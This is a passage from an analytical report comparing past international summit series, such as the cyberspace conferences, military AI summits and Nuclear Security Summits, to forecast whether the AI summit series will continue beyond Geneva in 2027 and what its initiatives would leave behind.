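President Biden opened the first Summit for Democracy online in December 2021. The United States co-hosted the second, in March 2023, with Costa Rica, the Netherlands, South Korea and Zambia, and South Korea held the third in Seoul a year later. No country seems to have offered to host a fourth. Biden's departure in January 2025 removed the series' main sponsor, but the series had apparently lacked a next host since the Seoul summit ended ten months earlier.

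The **summits on responsible military AI** are still going. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first in The Hague in February 2023, and both were among the hosts of the second in Seoul in September 2024. Their repeated involvement gave this series some of the overlap that the cyberspace conferences lacked. Spain held the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. Support for the summit texts has fallen. About 60 countries, not including China, endorsed the Seoul text, but only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the next one, and the United States and China did not. This series also has no obvious next host.

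The Nuclear Security Summits ended on purpose. President Obama started them in 2010 to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. The fourth and last summit, in 2016, adopted action plans for the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency, Interpol and two other groups to continue the work. Russia stayed away from it, so planning the end did not protect the series from rivalry between countries.

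South Korea has hosted at least one meeting of every series described here, including the AI summits. A meeting in Seoul is therefore a sign of active South Korean diplomacy, not of trouble for the series.

### Which warning signs do the AI summits show?

| Before the cyberspace conferences stopped | The AI summits in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gaps grew from about a year to 31 months | Gaps have grown from under 7 months to 16 |
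| A volunteer host withdrew | No known withdrawal |
| The last conference ended with no next host | Switzerland is preparing for 2027, and the Emirates have claimed 2028 |
| Governments could not agree on a declaration | 91 countries and organisations endorsed the latest one |
| The host showcased its own projects | So did India in 2026 |
| The UN set up its own processes soon afterwards | The UN Dialogue has begun, with one more session arranged |

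The military AI series has continued after gaps of 19 and 17 months, so the growing gaps between the AI summits, though worrying, may not mean the series is ending. A host using a summit as a showcase is also weak evidence of decline, because hosts of healthy conferences do the same. High attendance doesn't guarantee that a series will continue, since the cyberspace series stopped straight after its biggest conference.

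The supply of hosts is the most useful sign of whether a series will last, and the AI summits have a much better supply. Japan also wants to host, so it could step in if the Emirates withdrew. But offers can fall through, as Mexico's did after it volunteered in front of the whole conference in The Hague. The Emirates' claim to 2028 has less formal backing than Mexico's offer had.

Britain's reduced role seems less worrying. The AI series has already held two summits without Britain as an organiser, and the cyberspace conferences continued for six years after London. Losing the United States or the leading companies would be more serious, because they are a large part of why everyone else attends.

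The UN's effect on the summits is harder to judge. If governments renew its Dialogue on AI and use it for negotiations, diplomats may have less reason to attend a separate summit, as perhaps happened with cyberspace. If the Dialogue lapses after its 2027 session, the AI summits will face less competition.

These comparisons rest on only four older series, three of which have stopped. One was ended deliberately, and the other two stopped after several possible causes arose close together. None of the four concerned a technology on which companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars. The evidence supports a modest forecast that the AI summits will reach Geneva and probably 2028, but not much beyond that.

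### What would survive an ending?

The GFCE's history suggests that initiatives are more likely to survive if they have their own staff and a government or donor willing to pay them. Current AI, ROOST and the network of safety institutes would therefore probably survive the end of the summits. The International AI Safety Report might too, if Britain kept paying for it, but without a summit ministers would lose their current reason to read it.

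Company pledges would suffer most, because there would be no next summit to serve as a deadline.

If the AI summits ended, the work they started might continue without its original purpose, as happened with the cyberspace conferences. Foundations could keep paying for useful software, and institutes could keep comparing tests, without any government having to discuss what to do about a dangerous model. An orderly ending would assign that discussion to another body, as the nuclear summits did with their tasks. But a host can plan for this only if it knows that its summit is the last, and India could not have known that when it hosted the cyberspace conference in 2017.
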